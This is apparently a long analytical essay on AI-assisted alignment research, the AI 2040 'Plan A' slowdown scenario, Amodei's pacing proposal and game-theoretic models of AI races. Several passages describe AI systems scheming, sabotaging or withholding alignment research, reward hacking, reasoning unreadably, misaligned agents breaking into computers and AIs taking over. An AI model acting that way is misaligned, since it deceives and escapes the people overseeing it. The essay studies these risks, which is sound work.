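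Such an AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. Leike thought that the field had plenty of ideas and too few people to pursue them, so AI would let organisations turn money into research. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than inventing one, so researchers could ask a model for a million alignment ideas and keep the best. But choosing from so many makes mistakes in judging more serious, since the idea that seems best may be one whose flaws the judges can't see.

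*A minimal viable product for alignment* responds to doubts about whether people can judge an AI's alignment proposals. It argues that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they could not safely adopt a proposal invented by humans either. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains that the two cases still differ because researchers judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. They usually have good reason to think that the colleague is trying to do good research, but they know much less about what an AI is trying to do.

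OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the company's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

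The programme lasted less than one of its four planned years. Leike resigned in 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to lead research on the same goal. According to PrometheusRoot's *Jan Leike*, the resignation led the industry to discuss whether the frontier companies were really investing in safety. The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's commitment, but it is little evidence about whether the method can work, because the team did not have time to test it.

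Carlsmith makes the most careful version of this argument by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only route, people do all the alignment research themselves. On the other, they first build an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and continue with its help. An aligned superintelligence could do this research too, so building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP and finish with its help. But they might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could not build an aligned superintelligence alone.

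This shows that the helper route is possible whenever the humans-only route is, but not that the helper is worth building. Carlsmith notes that it would be silly to build a robot just to fold one's laundry. A helper is worth building when the task is very hard, the helper is much easier to make than the finished product, and time is short. Carlsmith thinks all three conditions plausibly hold for alignment.

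The shortage of time comes from recursive self-improvement, which Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop. Safe AI could create a second loop by improving the methods that keep the next AI safe. If AI speeds up only the capabilities loop, and alignment still depends on slow and scarce humans, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment is easy or someone restrains the capabilities loop.

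The research argument can then be set out like this:

1. Learning to align a superintelligence will take a great deal of difficult work.
2. Humans alone cannot do that work in the time they will have, and perhaps could not do it at all.
3. AI can do it faster or better.
4. People can get trustworthy alignment research out of AI before anyone builds an AI that they cannot control. *(The weakest premise.)*

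So AI has to do much of the work, and it can do it in time.

Premise 2 depends partly on politics. If governments could hold back AI for fifty years, the claim that humans are too slow would be much weaker, leaving only the claim that they are not clever enough. Carlsmith accepts that, with extreme restraint, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the most trusted researchers, who would probably be human for a while. Enhanced humans might also do the work, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. Carlsmith supports cautious efforts to enhance people but worries that they would take too long.

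Premise 4 is weaker still, because it depends on several uncertain things going right within a limited time. The AI must be good enough at research, people must be able to tell good research from bad, and the AI must not be working against them.

### Whether the argument is circular

Critics say the plan is circular. To rely on an AI's alignment research, people have to know that the AI is not misleading them, but working out how to know this is part of the problem they wanted the AI to solve.

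The usual reply is that trust comes in degrees. A system that suggests experiments to a human supervisor needs less trust than a superintelligence that runs the economy. Leike's proposed system would not need internet access, and it would not have to share everything it knew as long as it sometimes produced something useful that people could check. Modest trust in this system would support work on a somewhat stronger one, and the better methods from that work would justify trusting the stronger one.

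Carlsmith concedes that the charge rules out some versions of the plan. If people need AI help to build the first alignment MVP, then "on pain of circularity" the help has to come from something other than that MVP, such as a weaker AI. Carlsmith would start with empirical research, where experiments show whether an idea works. For example, researchers might train a model to hide a goal and see whether a new method finds it. People have a good record of judging work like this in physics and biology, so they should be able to judge it when an AI does it.

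With AI doing large amounts of empirical research, people could improve their methods for checking AI, such as studying what happens inside a model or splitting a hard judgement into small ones that weaker AIs can help with. Carlsmith would then use these methods to judge conceptual research, such as an argument that a safety plan will work on a system nobody has built yet. This stage is the most worrying because no experiment can settle whether such an argument is right. People can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy, where disagreements can last for centuries.

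All this would ideally happen in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to help enormously but, given the safeguards around it, cannot overpower humanity. It is unclear whether such a range exists, or whether developers would stay in it for long.

The reply is harder to defend if the AI is scheming, which means deliberately hiding bad intentions to gain power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best work. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and hoped that the first AIs capable of doing the research well would resemble them. If they did scheme, people could try to detect and prevent it, or use AIs without long-term goals. As a last resort, they could take research from suspected schemers and accept only what they could check very thoroughly. Carlsmith says this last idea should scare us and that our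 first response should be to look for another plan. Experiments have begun to test how much useful and honest research developers can get from AI they do not fully trust.

*AGI Ruin* raises a deeper objection, that some problems may appear only when an AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. An AI that cannot defeat its makers never faces a real choice about whether to, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI that can would behave. The staged reply partly meets this objection, because nobody has to go straight from a weak system to a superintelligence. But at some point people must move from systems that could not take over to one that could.

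Errors can also build up over several stages. If a plan needed five handovers from one AI to a stronger one, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of preserving alignment, all five would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Better methods might make the later handovers safer than the early ones, but a flaw that an early AI hid or missed could undermine every later stage.

One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* strongly supports getting weak AI to help with alignment research but sees many ways that delegating it could fail, and considers it about as important for humans to keep doing the research themselves. Carlsmith adds that even a successful alignment MVP would need time to work, and that rushing the research during an explosion in AI capability would be extremely dangerous. Automated research shortens the time for which someone has to restrain AI developers,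 but on Carlsmith's view that restraint is still necessary.

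## The case for slowing down by agreement while AI helps with alignment

If human researchers, enhanced or not, have to solve alignment themselves, a halt might have to last half a century. If AI does most of the research, governments may only have to restrain AI developers for about a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains the shorter estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks ten years would probably be too short for humans working alone, but that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times faster, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years.

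*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed plan of this kind. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* describes what its six authors think governments should do instead. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of the six, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the authors had the US make only good choices but tried to have every other country behave realistically, even if that thwarted the US.

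The scenario's American president has other options. Under Plan D, the companies race. Plan C regulates them, but only as far as the American lead over China allows, which gains a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI, and Plan S shuts development down. Each plan has its own short scenario, and in those for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US refuses to let China check American compliance.

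### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and the US and China make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. About 1.5 percent of existing chips might stay hidden. Development stops for about six months while the two countries set up the inspections.

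AI development then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but none may go above the ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies reach expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, rather than in 2030 as they would have without the deal.

Around 2035 the limit on AI capability stops rising, at a level where the authors think people can still control AI. The best models match top human experts in almost every profession. Companies keep copying them, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit its growth to about one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from the new wealth supports the rest. The slowdown limits how capable the AI is, but daily life still changes faster than ever.

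Much of the alignment work happens during this pause. At first nobody can trust the AIs, so people keep them in guarded data centres, where humans and other AIs monitor them. Researchers then try to make the AIs more honest by changing their training and studying how their behaviour and inner workings change. Kokotajlo expects that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, could produce AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell, although they might still fail in a situation nobody had tested. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on designs whose alignment people could understand thoroughly, or even prove.

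The extra time would also let companies do things they already know how to do but neglect in a race. For example, some of today's training tasks are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies look for these tasks and remove them, but a company in a hurry puts other work first. Present models also do much of their reasoning in words people can read. A future design might reason in a form that nobody can read and be five times as efficient. A company that refused to switch would lose the race, but under a shared ceiling all of them could keep using models with readable reasoning. Kokotajlo calls such sacrifices "safety taxes" and doubts that anyone could align a superintelligence at full speed without making them.

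Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Humans continue to run ordinary policy. The AIs begin work on superintelligence soon afterwards, but if nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause continues. Alexander would let trusted AIs take until 2100 if they needed to. A pause that long would need a far more durable agreement than the authors expect, at least until the AIs are trustworthy enough to help keep the peace.

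### The four principles

*Plan A* rests on four principles. One is to buy time by forbidding the rapid recursive self-improvement that would follow if companies automated AI research as fast as they could. AI would still improve, at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades.

The authors also want complete research transparency. Companies would publish their designs, their alignment methods and the activity logs of the data centres where they train models. Customers' conversations would stay private. Safety researchers everywhere could learn from the published work, and rival companies would have a commercial motive to point out each other's dangerous practices. Publication would also make it harder for a company or a president to give an AI secret loyalties. Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary auditors because a company could misbehave between visits or persuade them that dangerous training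 was harmless alignment research.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice* but calls it "a very tall order". The companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the US would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo himself thinks transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

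The principle of spreading access to AI follows largely from these two. If nobody can race ahead and everybody publishes, other companies and countries catch up, so no single company or government controls all the best AI. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent reviewer is about 70 percent confident that the plan would lead to many roughly equal AIs. Many owners would then have AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which is the situation Herd fears. The agreement would forbid them to use it that way, so their restraint would last only as long as the agreement did.

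The remaining principle is to make progress reversible. Suppose the US and China are a year away from superintelligence in 2029, and agree to wait but keep building data centres. If the agreement collapses in 2033, they might be only a month away, because they would have much more compute. A failed deal could therefore leave the world in more danger than no deal. To prevent this, under the proposal each country would be able to destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal.

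They suggest two ways to do it, and would use both. Chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country regularly supplied a code. Each country could also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one country tried to seize a data centre, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be captured. Either method would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington.

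The authors call this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and both economies would suffer badly. Kokotajlo considers this damage useful, since no government would accept it over a trade dispute. But it also makes the threat less believable. Kokotajlo accepts that a future president might let American companies begin recursive self-improvement after some real progress on alignment. Other governments might think it was probably safe and decide not to ruin their economies to stop it. The threat would therefore work better against a project that was obviously reckless than against one that mistakenly seemed safe.

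### How likely the authors think it is

The authors give *Plan A*, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. Together, these numbers give a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

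Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the first years, when they have little experience. His next biggest worry is that the deal will collapse, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy each other's compute, but includes no decision procedures. Kokotajlo says that each country would regulate its own companies, and that governments would argue over anything that frightened them. He expects this to be messy at first. The lack of decision procedures is a serious gap, because the plan's most likely failure is a bad decision.

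The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the US and China already interested in a deal like *Plan A*. These went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two, governments limited compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment hardly advanced. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

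Such games can expose flaws in a plan, but they provide little evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned.

Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about the beginning of the scenario. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, since China would take the offer more seriously. It would also save time. His median estimate is that AI companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario starts.

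### Slowing down for a year or two

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to accept a weaker version of this view during 2026. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies slowed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing in the essay that China is the country most likely to overtake the US in AI, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

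Eight months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

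His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, as Anthropic has promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

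Amodei proposes pacing AI development rather than halting it. Companies would keep training better models but take enough time to align each one and have outsiders confirm that it is aligned.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can study them to learn what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

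This is a good argument for slowing down now rather than in 2023, since nobody could have studied the Hugging Face agents before agents like them existed. But researchers will probably learn still more from next year's models, so a company could use the same argument to keep putting off a slowdown. The argument also doesn't show that a year or two is enough. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year even with AI's help, and is not sure that a decade would be enough.

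Amodei also wants the US to keep its lead. If China didn't take part, the democracies could slow only as much as that lead allowed, which is much the same as Plan C. Scher and colleagues estimated that China would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone. A slowdown would use up the lead more slowly than a pause, and Kokotajlo points out that China's progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Still, gaining two years would probably require an agreement with China, and Amodei is unsure to what extent one is possible.

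### Whether to limit chips or ideas

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that *Plan A* does too little about new algorithms. Researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would not prevent this. The commenter would license AI researchers and punish them for spreading discoveries, much as the US restricts research on radar and nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty would also ban publishing some research, while *Plan A* would require companies to publish theirs.

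The authors reply that their plan does include ways to slow work on algorithms. They also think restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. One author is open to stricter rules if the political will appears and someone can limit the drawbacks. Another participant in the discussion points out that, even with secrecy, if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a dangerous algorithm, and either could run it without telling the other. The commenter still prefers this arrangement to publication, but expects it to delay extinction by only a few years.

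Tom Davidson makes a related criticism in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought. Under *Plan A*, companies could invent new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Both compute and forbidden methods would therefore pile up like dry tinder during the agreement. More and more companies and countries would have enough of both to start an intelligence explosion. If one did so in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week.

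Davidson would rather restrict new data centres and let software improve, because if that agreement collapsed, countries would still need years to build the chips for a very fast race. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. More compute would also make it easier to use designs that are safer but less efficient. He also suspects that a new type of AI is more dangerous than many more copies of a familiar type.

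The choice depends partly on whether governments would destroy the chips when the time came. Kokotajlo admits they might not, and Davidson's version does not require them to.

### Whether a full shutdown would be better

Other critics want to stop development altogether, an option called Plan S. The authors take it seriously, and one of them wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". Their main objection is that a shutdown would not last. Alexander mentions the Iran nuclear deal, which survived for barely two years, and the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. This record doesn't clearly favour either plan. An agreement as durable as START would last long enough for the ten years *Plan A* needs or for a much longer halt, while one as fragile as the Iran deal would ruin both plans. Kokotajlo says he might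 switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

He also worries about covert projects. If everyone else stops, a hidden project will eventually get ahead, even with few chips. Under *Plan A*, the open projects can keep developing AI and stay ahead.

Supporters of a shutdown would use the time to make people smarter, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. One of the authors replies that a few enhanced geniuses might build superintelligence sooner. Raising the intelligence of the whole population would avoid that problem, but the author thinks it would almost certainly take at least 30 years.

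The underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. The commenter who argued for enhancement thinks humanity could be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, five years of work by expert-level AIs might achieve very little, especially if they are poor at the philosophical parts of the problem. One author concedes in *AI 2040 Plan A* that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, but hopes that many people will make progress on this during the years they spend working with human-level AI.

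### What a slowdown would delay

Any slowdown would also hurt people who need what AI could invent. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Alexander replies that *Plan A* would still bring a cure for cancer by 2035 and let the economy more than double in some years. He considers that much faster than the progress that opponents of any slowdown, such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, imagine without one. Kokotajlo adds that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend the next twenty years finding uses for the models they already have.

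This reply works only if AI is about to become as powerful as the authors expect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who doubts this should reject the plan. If progress would level off anyway, the limits would hold back useful inventions and prevent very little harm.

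## Whether rivals have reason to keep an agreement

A halt, a shared ceiling and a slowdown among companies all depend on rivals keeping a promise that one of them might gain by breaking. How much a rival expects to gain depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when rivals would no longer be tempted to cheat.

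### A worked example

Suppose two rivals, such as the US and China or two companies, can each hold back or race to build superintelligence. If there is a catastrophe, both score 0. Otherwise, if only one races, it scores 1 and the other scores 0.1. If both hold back, each scores 0.5. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the loser scores 0 rather than 0.1 because it has also paid for the race.

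Let q be the chance of catastrophe if one party races, and p the chance if both do. I take p to be higher, because two racers hurry each other. The expected scores are then:

- racing while the rival holds back: 1 − q
- both holding back: 0.5
- both racing: (1 − p) ÷ 2
- holding back while the rival races: 0.1 × (1 − q)

All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But changing only q and p produces three different games:

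| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one races (q) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race (p) | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Score for racing while the rival holds back | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score if both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score if both race | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Score for holding back while the rival races | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

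In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.5 if the rival holds back, and 0.4 instead of 0.09 if the rival races. So both race and get 0.4 each, although both would get 0.5 if they held back. A promise to hold back will fail on its own, so an agreement needs a penalty big enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each party does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a party scores 0.5 by holding back and 0.4 by racing. If its rival races, it scores 0.04 by holding back and 0.125 by racing. Neither wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping, but each will race if it fears that the other is about to. With these numbers, a party should hold back if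 it is more than about 46 percent sure that its rival will. If q were 0.51 instead of 0.6, it would have to be 88 percent sure.

In the harmony game, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a treaty. This result is not very robust. Once the rival is racing, the payoff is 0.01 for holding back and 0.005 for racing, and death is almost certain either way. The result also depends on the second racer making survival much less likely. With these scores, joining a race is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of survival by more than four fifths.

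### How much danger is enough

The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at q = 0.5 only because the example scores catastrophe exactly as far below mutual restraint as victory is above it. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more general rule. Let W be how much better winning is than nobody building, and D how much worse catastrophe is than nobody building. An agreement can hold without enforcement once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W ÷ (W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is ninety-nine times W.

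Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, so the rule might already apply to them. But a commenter on the post points out that leaders may not calculate this way. A chief executive or president who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see a quick victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which makes W very large for that person.

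Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, makes the related objection that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean never catching up. He therefore expects any arms control around superintelligence to be extremely unstable. He is right that the fear and the prize grow together, but the game depends on the ratio of harm to prize. A bigger prize is a reason to race only if the harm does not grow as fast.

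The example also assumes that both parties agree about the danger. Suppose one thinks q is 0.1 and p is 0.2, while the other thinks they are 0.6 and 0.75. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist would gladly keep the agreement if the optimist did, but knows the optimist will race and so races too, because 0.125 is better than 0.04. This is a serious problem for MIRI's hope that governments will hold back once they understand the threat, since both governments have to understand it, and each has to know that the other does.

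### What larger models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds much the same pattern in a more realistic game. Two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. An equilibrium in this game is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria if it is moderate, and pacing is the only one if it is high.

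In the model, two equally advanced firms are both better off pacing than racing if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g) × k. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed, and k is the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced together. If k were 10 percent a year and safety research moved at half of racing speed, the threshold would be 5 percent a year. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. But even if safety research nearly kept up with racing, the firms could still end up in the bad equilibrium, in which each races because the other does.

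For states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. They then ask how bad a loss of control must seem, compared with the benefit of a safe win, before pausing serves a country's own interest. Their formulas give these answers for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race:

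| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly certain that a lead will decide the race | At least 1.6 times as bad | At least 8.9 times as bad |
| Less certain | At least 0.8 times as bad | At least 2.2 times as bad |

The countries are in a stag hunt when the value lies between the two figures in each row. Uncertainty helps because a country has less reason to sprint when it is unsure whether it would win.

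When the countries are unequal, Roussel and colleagues find another possibility, which they call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on risky technology races, is somewhat more reassuring about this case. It finds that a laggard that is weak, or whose rival is only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

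Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the creation of safety institutes. These show that the subject has become respectable, but they are weaker evidence about what a government would give up. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The results so far treat the race as something like a single contest. In repeated games, people can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that this reasoning only partly carries over to AI. The game ends when somebody builds AGI, and a country can't punish a rival that has already won. In their model, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely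 to arrive in the next round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is a good reason to make an agreement early.

### More rivals and more information

Two players are the easy case, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races with any number of teams. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI is safe equals the team's chosen safety level. The model also includes enmity between teams, e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

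If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, then with n teams each will choose a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. With µ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
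| 2 teams, half the enmity | 0% | 42% |
| 5 teams, half the enmity | 60% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand in the race increases the danger. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that information lacks this reason to cut them. More teams usually increase the danger too. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak team is then less likely to win by taking risks.

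Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that two states in a technology race may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Inspections tell each side how the other is doing, and models disagree about whether that helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this information makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose their safety level once, can't make agreements, and can use what they learn only to decide how recklessly to race. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their firms can watch each other and react, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds. Inspections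 are therefore useful to parties that have agreed to hold back and want to know whether the other is doing so.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning parties can take an action that affects everyone. The party most likely to act is the one that most overestimates the benefits.

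Suppose ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With two companies it would be about 10 percent. Real companies read the same papers and hire from one another, so their mistakes are probably not independent. That would lower the chance of at least one release, but make it more likely that all the companies are wrong at once.

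The suggested remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for each party to defer to the group, for example by releasing a system only if most of the others would. Deferring leads to the wrong decision when the lone dissenter is right. The curse is particularly strong for open-weight models, because nobody can take back a mistaken release. It also means that better motives cannot replace rules that bind everyone, since one of ten careful companies can still misjudge a release.

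### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main assumption behind racing also gives the US reasons not to race. People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. They argue that, if so, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the US finished building it. An AI able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if its makers lost control of it. And the few people who did control it would hold enough power to end American democracy.

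If both governments see this, Katzke and Futerman argue, they are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative scores are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those scores, a government should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But that conclusion depends on the scores they chose. In the worked example, the required confidence was 46 percent in one stag hunt and 88 percent in another, and a government that puts the danger just above the switching point will want very good inspections.

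Katzke and Futerman also show how fear alone can start a race. Suppose the US thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, but that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the US. If the US considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence even though its project endangers everyone. It would prefer that neither country build it, and would stop if it had reason to believe that China would too.

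Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by adjusting a table of scores step by step:

| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

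Only the last line is a stag hunt. Counting the dangers of a mutual race leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, because it makes the bad outcome worse without making cheating less attractive. Two later steps turn it into a stag hunt. The first is doubt that the leader could dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival a little behind could steal the leader's model, copy its abilities by studying its answers, or sabotage the data centre, so a small lead might not give control over anyone. The second is their claim that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war.

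The case would be stronger if the score for racing alone were lowered to reflect the danger of a catastrophe, as it is in the worked example. A country that races alone can still lose control of its AI. The writer Katja Grace similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do so. They warn that a race can therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign that governments were racing to AGI, since states were investing little in frontier models and many of the best models were open-weight. Their warning still holds, although that observation is now dated.

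### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Another approach is to reduce what states can gain by racing. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state saw a rival trying to build superintelligence, it would disable the project, and if every state expected this, none would try. The state could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

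The worked example shows why this is attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone scored 0.9 and mutual restraint 0.5. Suppose the rival might find and wreck a lone project, leaving the racer with 0.2. If the chance of that were above 57 percent, racing alone would score less than 0.5 on average. An agreement could then hold even between parties who thought superintelligence was fairly safe, and who would therefore not be restrained by arguments about its danger.

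Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss several weaknesses:

- **It may not last.** Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but better algorithms and chips keep reducing the size of the data centre that a project needs.
- **It may come down to missiles.** AI could help a project to fix its software and catch spies. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, bombing is the only threat left, and the target may have nuclear weapons.
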